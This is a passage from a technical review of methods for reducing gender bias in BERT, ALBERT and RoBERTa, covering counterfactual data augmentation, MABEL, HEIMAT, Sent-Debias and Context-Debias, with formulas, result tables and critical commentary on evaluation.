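| STS-bias, correlation with share of women | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Biographies, slope of the TPR gap | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
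| DisCo with nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DisCo with names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Coreference accuracy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| STS accuracy | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Biographies accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

CDA reduced the coreference and STS correlations in both models and lowered accuracy by at most one point. On ALBERT, the coreference correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.12 with CDA and to 0.21 with dropout. That difference is within the noise, since the standard deviation over five training runs was 0.12 for CDA and 0.06 for dropout. BERT's STS correlation of 0.06 after CDA is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

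Dropout did better than CDA on BERT's coreference correlation, but accuracy on that task fell by five points. BERT's STS accuracy with dropout was 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so some runs must have performed very badly. On ALBERT, where the dropout rate was much lower, accuracy hardly changed.

Neither treatment improved the slope on the biographies for either model. Fine-tuning doesn't always undo the effect of a treatment, because Webster and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model for STS, and there the correlation fell. The coreference and STS tests are built from templates with pronouns or words like *man* and *woman*, which CDA swaps, while the biographies are real prose that shows gender in many other ways. The biographies also bring their own imbalance into fine-tuning. The wrong labels in this dataset call for some caution, but they can't easily explain on their own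 why none of the four results improved.

Dropout and CDA both reduced ALBERT's measured bias on coreference but raised its DisCo scores. The score with names rose from 3.1 to 3.9 with dropout and to 3.7 with CDA. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have concluded that both treatments failed.

### Names that the training never swapped

CDA removed nearly all of BERT's DisCo associations with gendered nouns but left those with names almost unchanged, at 3.1 compared with 3.4 before. Its word list contained no names, so Webster and colleagues tested how much CDA affects words outside its list. They swapped only first names beginning with A to M and continued pretraining case-sensitive BERT-large for 100,000 steps on the original and swapped sentences. They then measured DisCo separately for names from A to M and from N to Z. They ran the experiment three times, replacing each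 name with one of the same gender in one run, the opposite gender in another, and a randomly chosen gender in the third.

| DisCo score | Before | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A to M (swapped) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N to Z (not swapped) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gendered nouns (not swapped) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With random replacement, the score fell by 69% for swapped names and by 20% for the other names. Webster and colleagues take the 20% fall as a sign that CDA weakens a general concept of gender and not just the associations of individual words. The effect is modest, so if a developer leaves a word off the list, most of its associations will probably survive.

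The results also fit poorly with the counting argument for CDA. Replacing every name with one of the opposite gender gives exact balance, since each sentence then appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's, while replacing names with others of the same gender leaves the imbalance unchanged. If balance alone mattered, these two methods should differ greatly, yet the scores for swapped names are 2.6 and 2.5. Random replacement, which by counting alone should fall in between, worked best. Much of the benefit may come from detaching each name from its usual contexts, whatever the gender of its replacement. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and Webster and colleagues didn't include a model that continued training on unswapped text.

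### Does it work on more than one BERT?

Webster and colleagues compared the public BERT with a CDA model that they had pretrained from scratch, so the two models differ in their random starting weights as well as their text. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, measured how much the random start matters by pretraining BERT-base 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data. On the Winogender coreference test, the correlation with the share of women in an occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across these models. A comparison of two of them could therefore show a large drop in measured bias even though neither had been treated to reduce it.

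Sellam and colleagues then trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on Webster and colleagues' counterfactual data. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.626 to 0.623. To check whether chance could explain the fall, they drew 25 models and 60 occupations at random, allowing repeats, and recomputed the difference between each model and its treated version. Repeating this 1,000 times gave a *p*-value of 0.001.

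This is the best evidence that CDA reduces bias in BERT on a task, because each model is compared with itself. But CDA doesn't guarantee a good result for any one model. Correlations for the treated models still ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4, so the worst of them had a higher correlation than some untreated ones.

They also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on counterfactual text. These averaged 0.192, against 0.256 for continued training in the same analysis, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.132). If they had treated the 60 occupations as fixed and resampled only the models, the *p*-value would have been 0.005, and they might have recommended pretraining from scratch, which took two million steps, 40 times as many as continued training. On these figures, continued training is the sensible choice for a team that already has a BERT model.

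Sellam and colleagues didn't include ALBERT. The fall in its coreference correlation from 0.50 to 0.12 still rests on one new pretraining run.

### Smaller changes and better sentences

Continued pretraining changes all of BERT's weights, which means storing a second full model. ADELE, which Lauscher (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, proposed with two co-authors, confines CDA to small added networks called adapters. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package that includes ADELE, puts one adapter at the end of each layer and gives its formula as

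Adapter(*h*, *r*) = *U* · *g*(*D* · *h*) + *r*.

Here *h* is the vector that the layer has just computed, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base. The matrix *D* compresses it to *m* numbers, the function *g* transforms them, and the matrix *U* expands the result back to 768. The vector *r* is carried over from earlier in the layer, so the adapter only has to learn a correction to it. If *m* were 48, each adapter would have 2 × 48 × 768 = 73,728 weights. Twelve adapters would have about 885,000, less than 1% of BERT-base's 110 million.

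According to *FairDistillation*, ADELE trains only the adapters to predict hidden words in counterfactual text, and uses a third of BERT's pretraining corpus. A developer can remove the adapters to recover the original model. Lauscher and co-authors also used a multilingual BERT to transfer ADELE to six other languages.

Tian Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* that BERT with ADELE scores 54.20 on the gender items of CrowS-Pairs and 46.27 on those of StereoSet. (Tian Lan is not the Zhenzhong Lan of the ALBERT paper.) The StereoSet score is below 50 but closer to it than untreated BERT's 60.28, which suggests a mild over-correction.

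Some of the damage CDA does to a model comes from the quality of the swapped sentences. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on gender-swapped news commentary. The StereoSet gender score improved only from 59.95 to 58.55, while the language modelling score fell from 79.87 to 68.41. They attribute this to the difference between the swapped text and BERT's original pretraining text.

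The proposed remedy, Context-CDA, uses a larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. The method then samples several rephrasings of each sentence, groups those with the same meaning, and discards the 30% of sentences for which BERT's uncertainty about the meaning is highest. Training on the rest gave a stereotype score of 57.75 and a language score of 78.67, so BERT kept nearly all of its language ability. On the biographies and Bias-NLI, though, Context-CDA did no better than plain CDA.

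Swapping does not always do so much damage. In Meade and colleagues' scores, which He and colleagues reprint, CDA lowered BERT's language score only from 84.17 to 83.08, though it also lowered the stereotype score by less than a point, from 60.28 to 59.61. Parihar and colleagues needed 75 to 85 passes over their corpus before the bias scores settled, and so much repetition of narrow text could do harm by itself. They don't report a model trained equally long on unswapped news, which would show whether the repetition or the swapping was responsible. A general language score can also miss some losses. *DiFair* (2023) found that CDA greatly weakened BERT-large's use of gender where a sentence calls for it.

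### A near-perfect score on a new measure

Hossain and colleagues report by far the largest reductions from CDA. For BERT-base, their bias score for *he* and *she* fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and for *his* and *her* from 2.51 to 0.36. The score is MALoR, the "mean absolute log of ratio", which they introduce in the same paper. They hide the pronoun in 51 sentences such as "[blank] dreams of being a good [occupation]", fill in each of 60 occupations, and compute

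MALoR = mean over occupations of | mean over sentences of log₂(*P*(*he*) / *P*(*she*)) |.

A score of 0 means that neither pronoun has an advantage. Since 2 to the power 1.27 is 2.4, untreated BERT-base typically gave one pronoun 2.4 times the probability of the other. After treatment, the ratio was about 1.06.

The training data explain much of this success. Hossain and colleagues selected fewer than 7,000 news sentences, each containing a pronoun and one of the 60 occupations that MALoR uses, and trained on them for 200 passes while tracking MALoR. The training and the test therefore covered the same occupations, and the paper has no other bias measure to show whether the effect extends to others. They also trained separate models for *he* and *she*, for *his* and *her*, and for first names, so no single model achieved all the reported scores.

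MALoR also doesn't correct for a general preference for one pronoun, as Kurita and colleagues' log probability score does. A model that made *he* 2.4 times as probable as *she* for every occupation would score 1.27 without distinguishing between occupations. Training on equal numbers of *he* and *she* would quickly remove this general preference. BERT did have occupational stereotypes before treatment, since it favoured *she* for nurses and secretaries, but the fall in MALoR doesn't separate a reduction in these stereotypes from the loss of a general preference for *he*.

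The study debiased BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT, a compressed BERT. It also tested ALBERT and RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, but did not debias them. Without debiasing, ALBERT's scores for *he* and *she* were 0.62 (base) and 0.25 (large), both lower than BERT-base's, but its scores for *his* and *her* were about as high as BERT's. Hossain and colleagues explain that the tokenisers of ALBERT and RoBERTa split many occupation words into pieces. That prevents a test in which the model must fill a single blank with an occupation, but it is a weaker reason not to train the models with CDA, which Webster and colleagues had already done with ALBERT in 2020.

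### Making swapped sentences count as equivalent

Plain CDA trains the model on a sentence and its swapped copy separately, without linking the two. MABEL, developed by He and colleagues, adds that link to the training objective. It starts from entailment pairs, in which one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "A man is chopping onions" implies "A man is preparing food". He and colleagues took 134,000 pairs with at least one gender word from two public datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and made a swapped copy of each. MABEL then trains BERT on three losses, the quantities that training tries to minimize.

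The contrastive loss keeps the meaning of sentences intact. Let *p* and *h* be the vectors of a premise and its hypothesis, *p̂* and *ĥ* those of the swapped versions, and sim the cosine similarity. For pair *i* in a batch, the loss is

L_CL = −log [ exp(sim(*pᵢ*, *hᵢ*)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(sim(*pᵢ*, *hⱼ*)/τ) + exp(sim(*pᵢ*, *ĥⱼ*)/τ) ) ],

plus the same expression with *p̂ᵢ* and *ĥᵢ* in the numerator's place and *p̂ᵢ* throughout. The number τ controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates from distant ones. The loss becomes small when each premise is much closer to its own hypothesis than to any other in the batch. The sum in the denominator includes the hypothesis's own swapped copy. The loss therefore pushes "A man is chopping onions" away from "A woman is preparing food", which it doesn't imply, and the model keeps some knowledge of gender.

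The alignment loss addresses the bias:

L_AL = mean over pairs of ( sim(*p̂ᵢ*, *ĥᵢ*) − sim(*pᵢ*, *hᵢ*) )².

If the sentences about a man chopping onions and a man preparing food have a similarity of 0.80, and the same sentences about a woman have a similarity of 0.70, the pair contributes 0.01 to the loss. The loss is 0 when the two similarities are equal, even if the vectors for *man* and *woman* differ.

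He and colleagues also tried two losses that do pull each sentence directly towards its gender-swapped copy, but these worked less well. After fine-tuning on natural language inference, the model trained with the standard alignment loss had a net neutral score (the average probability of the correct answer) of 0.917 on Bias-NLI, compared with 0.897 and 0.844 for the models trained with the alternatives.

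The third loss, L_MLM, is the ordinary one for predicting hidden words. The full objective is

L = (1 − α) L_CL + α L_AL + λ L_MLM, with α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1.

Training takes less than two hours on four consumer graphics cards. On StereoSet, BERT's gender score fell from 60.28 to 56.92 and its language score rose slightly, from 84.17 to 84.80. The CrowS-Pairs gender score fell from 57.25 to 50.76. Because He and colleagues had used StereoSet to choose the learning rate and α, CrowS-Pairs is the more independent test, though it is also smaller.

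Removing one loss at a time shows what each contributes.

| Version of MABEL | StereoSet language score | StereoSet gender score | CrowS-Pairs gender score | Net neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 84.6 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 0.917 |
| Without hidden-word loss | 55.8 | 51.1 | 44.3 | 0.970 |
| Without contrastive loss | 84.9 | 57.2 | 54.6 | 0.858 |
| Without alignment loss | 85.0 | 57.3 | 54.2 | 0.878 |

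When MABEL is trained without the hidden-word loss, its StereoSet gender score looks excellent, but its language score is barely above 50, the score for random guessing. This is because the part of BERT that turns vectors into words no longer fits the retrained vectors. The same model does very well on Bias-NLI, where fine-tuning adds a new output layer. Dropping the alignment loss, the only one aimed directly at bias, worsens the StereoSet score by just one point and the CrowS-Pairs score by about three. Much of MABEL's effect must therefore come from the swapped data and the contrastive loss.

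The choice of sentence pairs also affects the results. Replacing entailment pairs with contradictory pairs lowered the language score to 76.9 and net neutral to 0.710. With unlabelled single sentences, the scores were 78.4 and 0.780. The 21,500 entailment pairs from MNLI alone gave a better StereoSet result than the 112,700 from SNLI, probably because MNLI covers many kinds of writing, while SNLI consists of image captions.

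### MABEL on inference and coreference

He and colleagues fine-tuned MABEL and several other task-agnostic models on SNLI, then tested them on Bias-NLI.

| Model | Net neutral | Fraction neutral |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.799 | 0.879 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.793 | 0.911 |
| Context-Debias | 0.858 | 0.906 |
| FairFil | 0.829 | 0.883 |
| MABEL | 0.900 | 0.977 |

MABEL has a clear lead, but it had already trained on inference data, which might help on an inference test whether or not it reduces bias. He and colleagues checked this with SimCSE, a model trained on SNLI entailment pairs without gender swapping. It scored 0.830 for net neutral and 0.951 for fraction neutral. The fairest comparison is with the version of MABEL trained only on SNLI, which scored 0.885 and 0.973. On that comparison, ordinary entailment training accounts for about three quarters of the gain over BERT in fraction neutral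 and about a third in net neutral. Gender swapping adds a further gain, mostly by making the model more confident in the right answer.

WinoBias is a better test of MABEL because coreference resolution wasn't part of its training. He et al. fine-tuned each model on OntoNotes, a standard coreference dataset, then compared its F1 scores on sentences that fit a stereotype with its scores on sentences that go against one.

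| Model | World knowledge needed: against / with stereotype | Gap | Grammar suffices: against / with stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.0 / 86.6 | 32.8 | 82.2 / 94.7 | 12.5 |
| Sent-Debias | 54.1 / 85.1 | 31.0 | 83.3 / 94.7 | 11.4 |
| Context-Debias | 59.4 / 85.5 | 26.1 | 83.6 / 93.2 | 9.6 |
| FairFil | 53.2 / 85.8 | 32.4 | 77.4 / 91.4 | 14.0 |
| MABEL | 61.2 / 84.9 | 23.7 | 92.8 / 96.2 | 3.4 |

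Where grammar settles who *she* refers to, MABEL removed almost three quarters of the gap by getting more of the difficult sentences right. A gap of 23.7 points remains where the model has to infer the answer, and stereotypes still decide many of those cases. MABEL scored 73.5 on ordinary OntoNotes text, the same as BERT.

MABEL did less well on two other tests. On the biographies, it and the other task-agnostic models stayed close to untreated BERT. On SEAT, which tests associations between sentence vectors, the average effect size rose from 0.354 for BERT to 0.499 for MABEL, which means more bias. He and colleagues passed the vectors through an extra layer, so their figure for BERT differs from the 0.620 of Meade and colleagues. They put the SEAT scores in an appendix because they consider the test unreliable, and there are good grounds for that view.

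### FairFil, Auto-Debias and HEIMAT

FairFil (Cheng et al., 2021) also uses a contrastive loss, but it leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small filter on top to give a sentence and its gender-swapped copy similar vectors. It was among the best methods on SEAT. He et al. then tested it more widely, using their own implementation because no code was available. Its StereoSet gender score was an almost perfect 50.93, but that score has no value here because its language score of 44.85 was worse than random guessing. FairFil also did slightly worse than BERT on the grammatical half of WinoBias.

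Auto-Debias, by Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022), does not need a training corpus. It searches for short prompts that make BERT's predictions differ most between words for men and words for women, then trains BERT to make those predictions agree. BERT's CrowS-Pairs gender score with Auto-Debias was 54.92. The method still needs a list of gender words and a list of 5,000 common words, and it took Lan and colleagues 20 hours to run.

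Their own method, HEIMAT, aims to avoid both the corpus and the hand-made lists by having the model supply the words. It works as follows:

1. Another language model, DeepSeek, helps to fill six templates with details of people's jobs, hobbies or traits. One resulting prompt describes a long-haul truck driver of twenty years' standing "and this person's gender is widely described as [blank]".
2. The model under treatment fills the blank, and the program keeps its five most probable words.
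3. Further prompts ask the same model for opposites and related terms. If it has answered *male*, this step might add *female* and *man*.
4. The program writes a set of sentences that are identical except for these words and puts a blank where the job or other detail stood.
5. Training makes the model's predictions for the blank agree across the set.

For the last step, HEIMAT uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the model's probability distributions for the *n* sentences and *p̄* is their average, the loss is

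L = (1/*n*) Σᵢ KL(*pᵢ* ‖ *p̄*),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Suppose the model considers only *doctor* and *nurse*, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after *man* and 0.2 and 0.8 after *woman*. The average is 0.5 for each word, and the loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193. If training brings the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45 after *man*, and the reverse after *woman*, the loss falls to 0.005.

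The procedure takes half an hour. On BERT, it gave a CrowS-Pairs gender score of 50.00 and a StereoSet gender score of 52.67, and it reduced the average SEAT effect from 0.621 to 0.183. But the loss measures only whether predictions agree, so it would also be 0 if the model predicted the same nonsense after *man* and *woman*. Unlike MABEL's objective, it has no hidden-word loss to prevent this. Lan and colleagues report StereoSet's stereotype score without its language score, the measure that revealed the problem with FairFil. They found that the treated BERT performs normally after fine-tuning on standard language tasks, so its representations are probably sound. However, these tasks add a new output layer and don't test the word predictions on which the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores depend.

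HEIMAT is one of the few recent methods with results for ALBERT, and they are weaker. The CrowS-Pairs gender score fell from 57.25 to 54.25, a change of about eight of the 262 gender pairs. Meade and colleagues had measured 48.09 for untreated ALBERT-base, nine points below HEIMAT's starting score. That gap is three times the improvement. HEIMAT also targeted race, but ALBERT's race score rose from 51.36 to 53.49, further from 50. In an example with a doctor and a nurse in a hospital, the treated ALBERT did give *he* and *she* more similar probabilities than before.

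Lan and colleagues also had DeepSeek write new prompts adapted to French, where articles and adjectives change with gender. The gender score of CamemBERT, a French model, fell from 57.01 to 52.34. FrALBERT, a French ALBERT, had little bias to correct, and its score went from 47.66 to 47.98. None of these experiments, in English or French, measured bias in a model fitted to a task.

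## Where inside the model does gender bias sit, and can it be removed there?

A developer can train a model on gender-swapped text without knowing how the model stores gender. Sent-Debias and Context-Debias, however, rely on the assumption that gender corresponds to one or a few directions in the model's vector space. Under this assumption, a neutral word such as *surgeon* is biased to the extent that its vector extends along those directions, and removing that part of the vector can reduce the bias.

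### Gender as a direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, introduced this assumption for older systems with one fixed vector per word. They used vectors of 300 numbers, trained on Google News articles. They took ten pairs of words, such as *she* and *he*, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences weren't parallel, partly because a word like *man* has several uses. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. A single direction accounted for most of the variation. This is the gender direction *g*, a vector of length 1.

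If a neutral word's vector *w* also has length 1, its component along *g* equals the cosine between the two. The direct bias of a set of neutral words is

DirectBias = mean of |cos(*w*, *g*)|ᶜ over all words *w* in the set,

where a larger *c* gives less weight to slight leanings. With *c* = 1, the score for 327 occupations was 0.08. To neutralise a word, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted its component along *g* and rescaled the rest to length 1:

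*w*′ = (*w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*) / ‖*w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*‖.

The subtraction is called an orthogonal projection because the remaining vector is at right angles to *g*. They didn't neutralise words like *mother*, whose meaning includes gender.

They also recognised an indirect form of bias, in which two neutral words are similar because both lean towards the same gender. *Receptionist* was closer to *softball* than to *football*, and they calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to *softball*.

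Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much of this indirect bias survives the projection. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, excluding inherently gendered words. A clustering algorithm, given no information about gender, split the neutralised vectors into two groups that matched the words' original leanings in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the projection. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 neutralised words correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of 4,000 others. *Nurse*, for example, is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, even though it may no longer be closer to *she* than to *he*.

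Some of this clustering reflects subject matter. The most male-leaning words included *training camp* and *knee surgery*, which would be similar in any sensible set of vectors. A program that sorts résumés can use such words as a substitute for gender whatever the reason they cluster. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

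### Subtracting the direction from sentence vectors

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, extended the projection to BERT, where a word's vector depends on its sentence. Their method, Sent-Debias, has four steps:

1. List pairs of attribute words, such as *man* and *woman*.
2. Find real sentences that contain one of these words, and make a gender-swapped copy of each. Liang and colleagues drew on Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, television dialogue and spoken video reviews.
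3. Run all the sentences through BERT, centre each pair of sentence vectors on its own mean, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions *v₁* to *vₖ* along which the pairs differ.
4. Subtract from every new sentence vector *h* its components along these directions: *ĥ* = *h* − Σⱼ (*h* · *vⱼ*) *vⱼ*.

The paper's formula for step 3 subtracts the mean of all male sentences from each male sentence, and does the same for the female ones. Taken literally, this would cancel the average difference between the genders before the analysis began. Bolukbasi and colleagues centred each pair on its own mean, which preserves that difference. The subscript in Liang and colleagues' outline of their algorithm fits this version.

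To illustrate the subtraction, suppose each sentence's vector has two numbers instead of 768. "He fixed the car" is (5, 4) and "She fixed the car" is (1, 1), while "He read a novel" is (6, 1) and "She read a novel" is (2, −2). Both pairs differ by (4, 3). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the gender direction *v* = (0.8, 0.6).

"The surgeon arrived" has the vector (3, 1). Its component along the gender direction *v* = (0.8, 0.6) is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3, and subtracting 3*v* = (2.4, 1.8) leaves (0.6, −0.8). "The nurse arrived" has the vector (−2, 0) and a component of −1.6, so subtracting −1.6*v* leaves (−0.72, 0.96). Neither sentence now has a component along *v*, but the two vectors point in opposite directions. If the other stereotypically male jobs ended up on the surgeon's side and the stereotypically female ones on the nurse's, a classifier could still separate the two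 groups, as Gonen and Goldberg found with word vectors.

The subtraction also affects sentences that state a gender. In the example, "He fixed the car" and "She fixed the car" both become (−0.12, 0.16), so the sentence vector no longer shows whether a man or a woman fixed it. Liang and colleagues concede that gender should stay in a sentence like "she gave birth to me", but they applied the subtraction to every sentence because they had no reliable way to pick out the neutral ones.

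On BERT, Sent-Debias lowered the average size of six SEAT effects from 0.354 to 0.256. The average was 0.298 when step 2 used template sentences instead of real ones, so the variety of real text helped. In one of the six tests, the method overshot, moving the link between general gender words and career or family from 0.108 to −0.437. Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then estimated the gender direction again and removed it. Four of the six effects then moved further from zero. SEAT should favour Sent-Debias, since it compares the same sentence vectors that the method corrects.

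By the time Sent-Debias acts, BERT's 12 layers have already done their work. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, tried the same kind of subtraction earlier in the model. They measured bias with BERT's other pretraining task, which is to judge whether one sentence could follow another. For example, BERT gave a probability of 0.9986 to a mother in a polka dot dress baking "cookies and pies all day", but only 0.0253 to her wanting another degree. For a father, both continuations scored about 0.99. Their bias score, Strength, combines the four probabilities:

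*s* = *p*(stereotype) − *p*(anti-stereotype) + *p*(swapped stereotype) − *p*(swapped anti-stereotype).

For the mother and father, *s* is 0.969. Strength is the average of *s* over the most biased tenth of the items. In the table, each projection also includes all the later ones, and each score is the best across all settings.

| Where the projection begins | Settings tried | Strength |
|---|---|---|
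| No projection | – | 0.307 |
| Sent-Debias | – | 0.311 |
| Final sentence vector | 2 | 0.308 |
| Layer 12 | 8 | 0.288 |
| Layer 11 | 32 | 0.247 |
| Layer 11, including its attention | 32 | 0.194 |

Dawkins and colleagues found that Sent-Debias and their own projection of the final sentence vector made almost no difference to Strength, while projecting from layer 11 reduced it by a fifth, or by more than a third with attention included. The comparison somewhat favours the deeper projections, because they tried 32 settings for them and only two for the final vector, and chose the best by test score. But layer 11 did better with attention than without it, even though both had the same number of settings, so the number of settings can't explain the whole trend.

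### Retraining the layers with Context-Debias

*The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) used a projection to remove the *he*–*she* direction from BERT's fixed input vectors, before the first layer, and left the layers themselves unchanged. Those layers still hold whatever associations they learned in pretraining, so they can reintroduce gender when they combine the words of a sentence.

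Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) retrained the model in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*. Their method, Context-Debias, needs a list of feminine and masculine attribute words and a list of stereotyped target words, such as *doctor* and *nurse*. They used a corpus of news commentary, from which they took 11,023 sentences with feminine words, 42,489 with masculine words and 34,148 with target words.

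The method first gives each attribute word *a* a single vector per layer. If *Eᵢ*(*a*, *x*) is the vector of *a* at layer *i* in sentence *x*, then

*vᵢ*(*a*) = mean of *Eᵢ*(*a*, *x*) over all sentences *x* that contain *a*.

The bias loss compares these averages with the vectors of the target words *t* in their own sentences:

*Lᵢ* = Σₜ Σₓ Σₐ ( *vᵢ*(*a*) · *Eᵢ*(*t*, *x*) )².

The loss is 0 when every target word is orthogonal to every attribute word, which is a stricter condition than being equally close to *he* and *she*. If the inner product of *surgeon* is 3 with *he* and 1 with *she*, the loss is 9 + 1 = 10. If both inner products were 2, *surgeon* would be equally close to both words, but the loss would still be 8. In general, if *m* is the average of the *he* and *she* vectors and *d* is half their difference, the loss for a target vector *t* is 2(*t* · *m*)² + 2(*t* · *d*)². Only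 the second term measures the difference between the genders. The first term pushes *surgeon* away from whatever *he* and *she* have in common, which may include that they refer to people.

A second loss limits the damage by keeping the vectors close to those of the original model:

*L*_reg = Σₓ Σ_w Σᵢ ‖ *Eᵢ*(*w*, *x*) − *Eᵢ*ᵒʳⁱᵍ(*w*, *x*) ‖².

It covers every word *w* and every layer, but only in sentences that contain attribute words, where the model should keep its knowledge of gender. The full objective is

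*L* = α*Lᵢ* + β*L*_reg, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8.

Kaneko and Bollegala applied the bias loss at the first layer, the last layer or all layers. At each of these, the loss used either the target word's vector alone (token level) or the vectors of every word in its sentence (sentence level), which gives six settings. The layer determines where the loss compares the vectors, but training can change any weight that contributes to them, so a loss at the last layer can alter the whole model. In ALBERT, even a loss at the first layer changes all the layers, because they share their weights.

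The table covers all six settings. The SEAT columns give the average size of three effects (career and family, mathematics and arts, science and arts), calculated from the separate scores. Lower is better. The task columns give the average score on five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests.

| Setting | BERT, SEAT | BERT, tasks | RoBERTa, SEAT | RoBERTa, tasks | ALBERT, SEAT | ALBERT, tasks |
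|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 75.8 | 1.19 | 80.6 | 0.63 | 79.2 |
| All layers, token | 0.46 | 74.9 | 0.23 | 68.7 | 0.12 | 67.5 |
| All layers, sentence | 0.53 | 69.9 | 1.09 | 68.9 | 0.33 | 66.4 |
| Last layer, token | 0.89 | 75.2 | 0.74 | 69.3 | 0.91 | 66.3 |
| Last layer, sentence | 1.21 | 75.6 | 0.87 | 66.6 | 0.28 | 68.2 |
| First layer, token | 0.69 | 75.0 | 0.65 | 68.8 | 0.45 | 67.6 |
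| First layer, sentence | 0.74 | 74.3 | 0.68 | 68.8 | 0.68 | 67.1 |
| "Random" control | 0.51 | 75.9 | 0.73 | 66.5 | 0.61 | 66.7 |

Applying the loss to the target word at all layers gave the lowest SEAT average for every model. BERT improved in only two of the six settings, and its average nearly doubled with the sentence-level loss at the last layer. Kaneko and Bollegala used the career and family test to choose their training settings, so that part of the score isn't an independent check.

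The debiasing that gave RoBERTa and ALBERT low SEAT scores also made them much less accurate on language tasks. With the token-level loss at all layers, RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell from 93.8 to 78.1. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence entails another, its accuracy fell from 71.8 to 53.8, and guessing would give about 50. ALBERT's film review score fell from 92.2 to 78.1.

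### What the random control can show

The removal of gender does not seem to explain the lost accuracy, because the task averages were lower with the random control than with proper debiasing. RoBERTa's average fell to 66.5 with the control, compared with 68.7 with proper debiasing. ALBERT's was slightly lower with the control, at 66.7 compared with 67.5.

For the random control, Kaneko and Bollegala pooled their attribute and target words, then drew new attribute and target lists from that pool rather than from the whole dictionary. The control might therefore push *nurse* away from *engineer*, or *she* away from *doctor*. Some pairs, like the second, still combine a gender word with an occupation, as in the real method. So the control tests whether the words need to be in the right lists, but it doesn't test what would happen with words unrelated to gender.

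RoBERTa and ALBERT lose about as much accuracy with scrambled lists as with the real ones. Most of the gap between 68.7 and 66.5 comes from WNLI, a small test of pronouns. RoBERTa scored exactly 56.3 on it before debiasing and in all six settings, probably because it gave the same answer every time. Without WNLI, the averages are 86.7 for the original RoBERTa, 71.8 after debiasing and 70.8 for the control. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to further training and lose what they learned in pretraining. The control results are consistent with that explanation, but retraining a model with only the second loss, or with lists of unrelated words, would test it better.

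On SEAT, the scrambled control lists left ALBERT's average score almost unchanged, at 0.61, while the correct lists lowered it to 0.12, so the choice of words mattered for ALBERT. BERT's average was 0.51 with the scrambled lists and 0.46 with the correct ones. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, and a gap of 0.05 is too small to show that the correct lists mattered. On natural language inference, too, the scrambled lists gave BERT almost two thirds of the improvement in net neutral that the correct lists did.

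Kaneko and Bollegala plotted how much gender information each stereotyped word retained. In ALBERT, the words clustered near zero, which they call over-debiasing. In RoBERTa, the words ranged from zero to about one, so many kept much of their gender information.

### Which layers hold gender information?

A model can have a low bias score at the last layer and still have bias in earlier ones. After token-level debiasing of all layers, ALBERT's career and family effect was 0.16 at the last layer but averaged 0.46 across the layers.

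Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, examined each layer with a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a person's gender from the model's vectors. They used the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Accuracy alone is a poor measure for a probe, because a probe with enough training can find patterns even in the vectors of an untrained network. They therefore measured how efficiently the probe learns, using a method called minimum description length:

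1. Imagine sending someone the gender label of every biography. With two labels and no other information, each label costs one bit.
2. Send the first block of labels at this price, then train the probe on that block.
3. Use the probe to predict the next block. If it gives the correct label a probability *p*, that label costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
4. Retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

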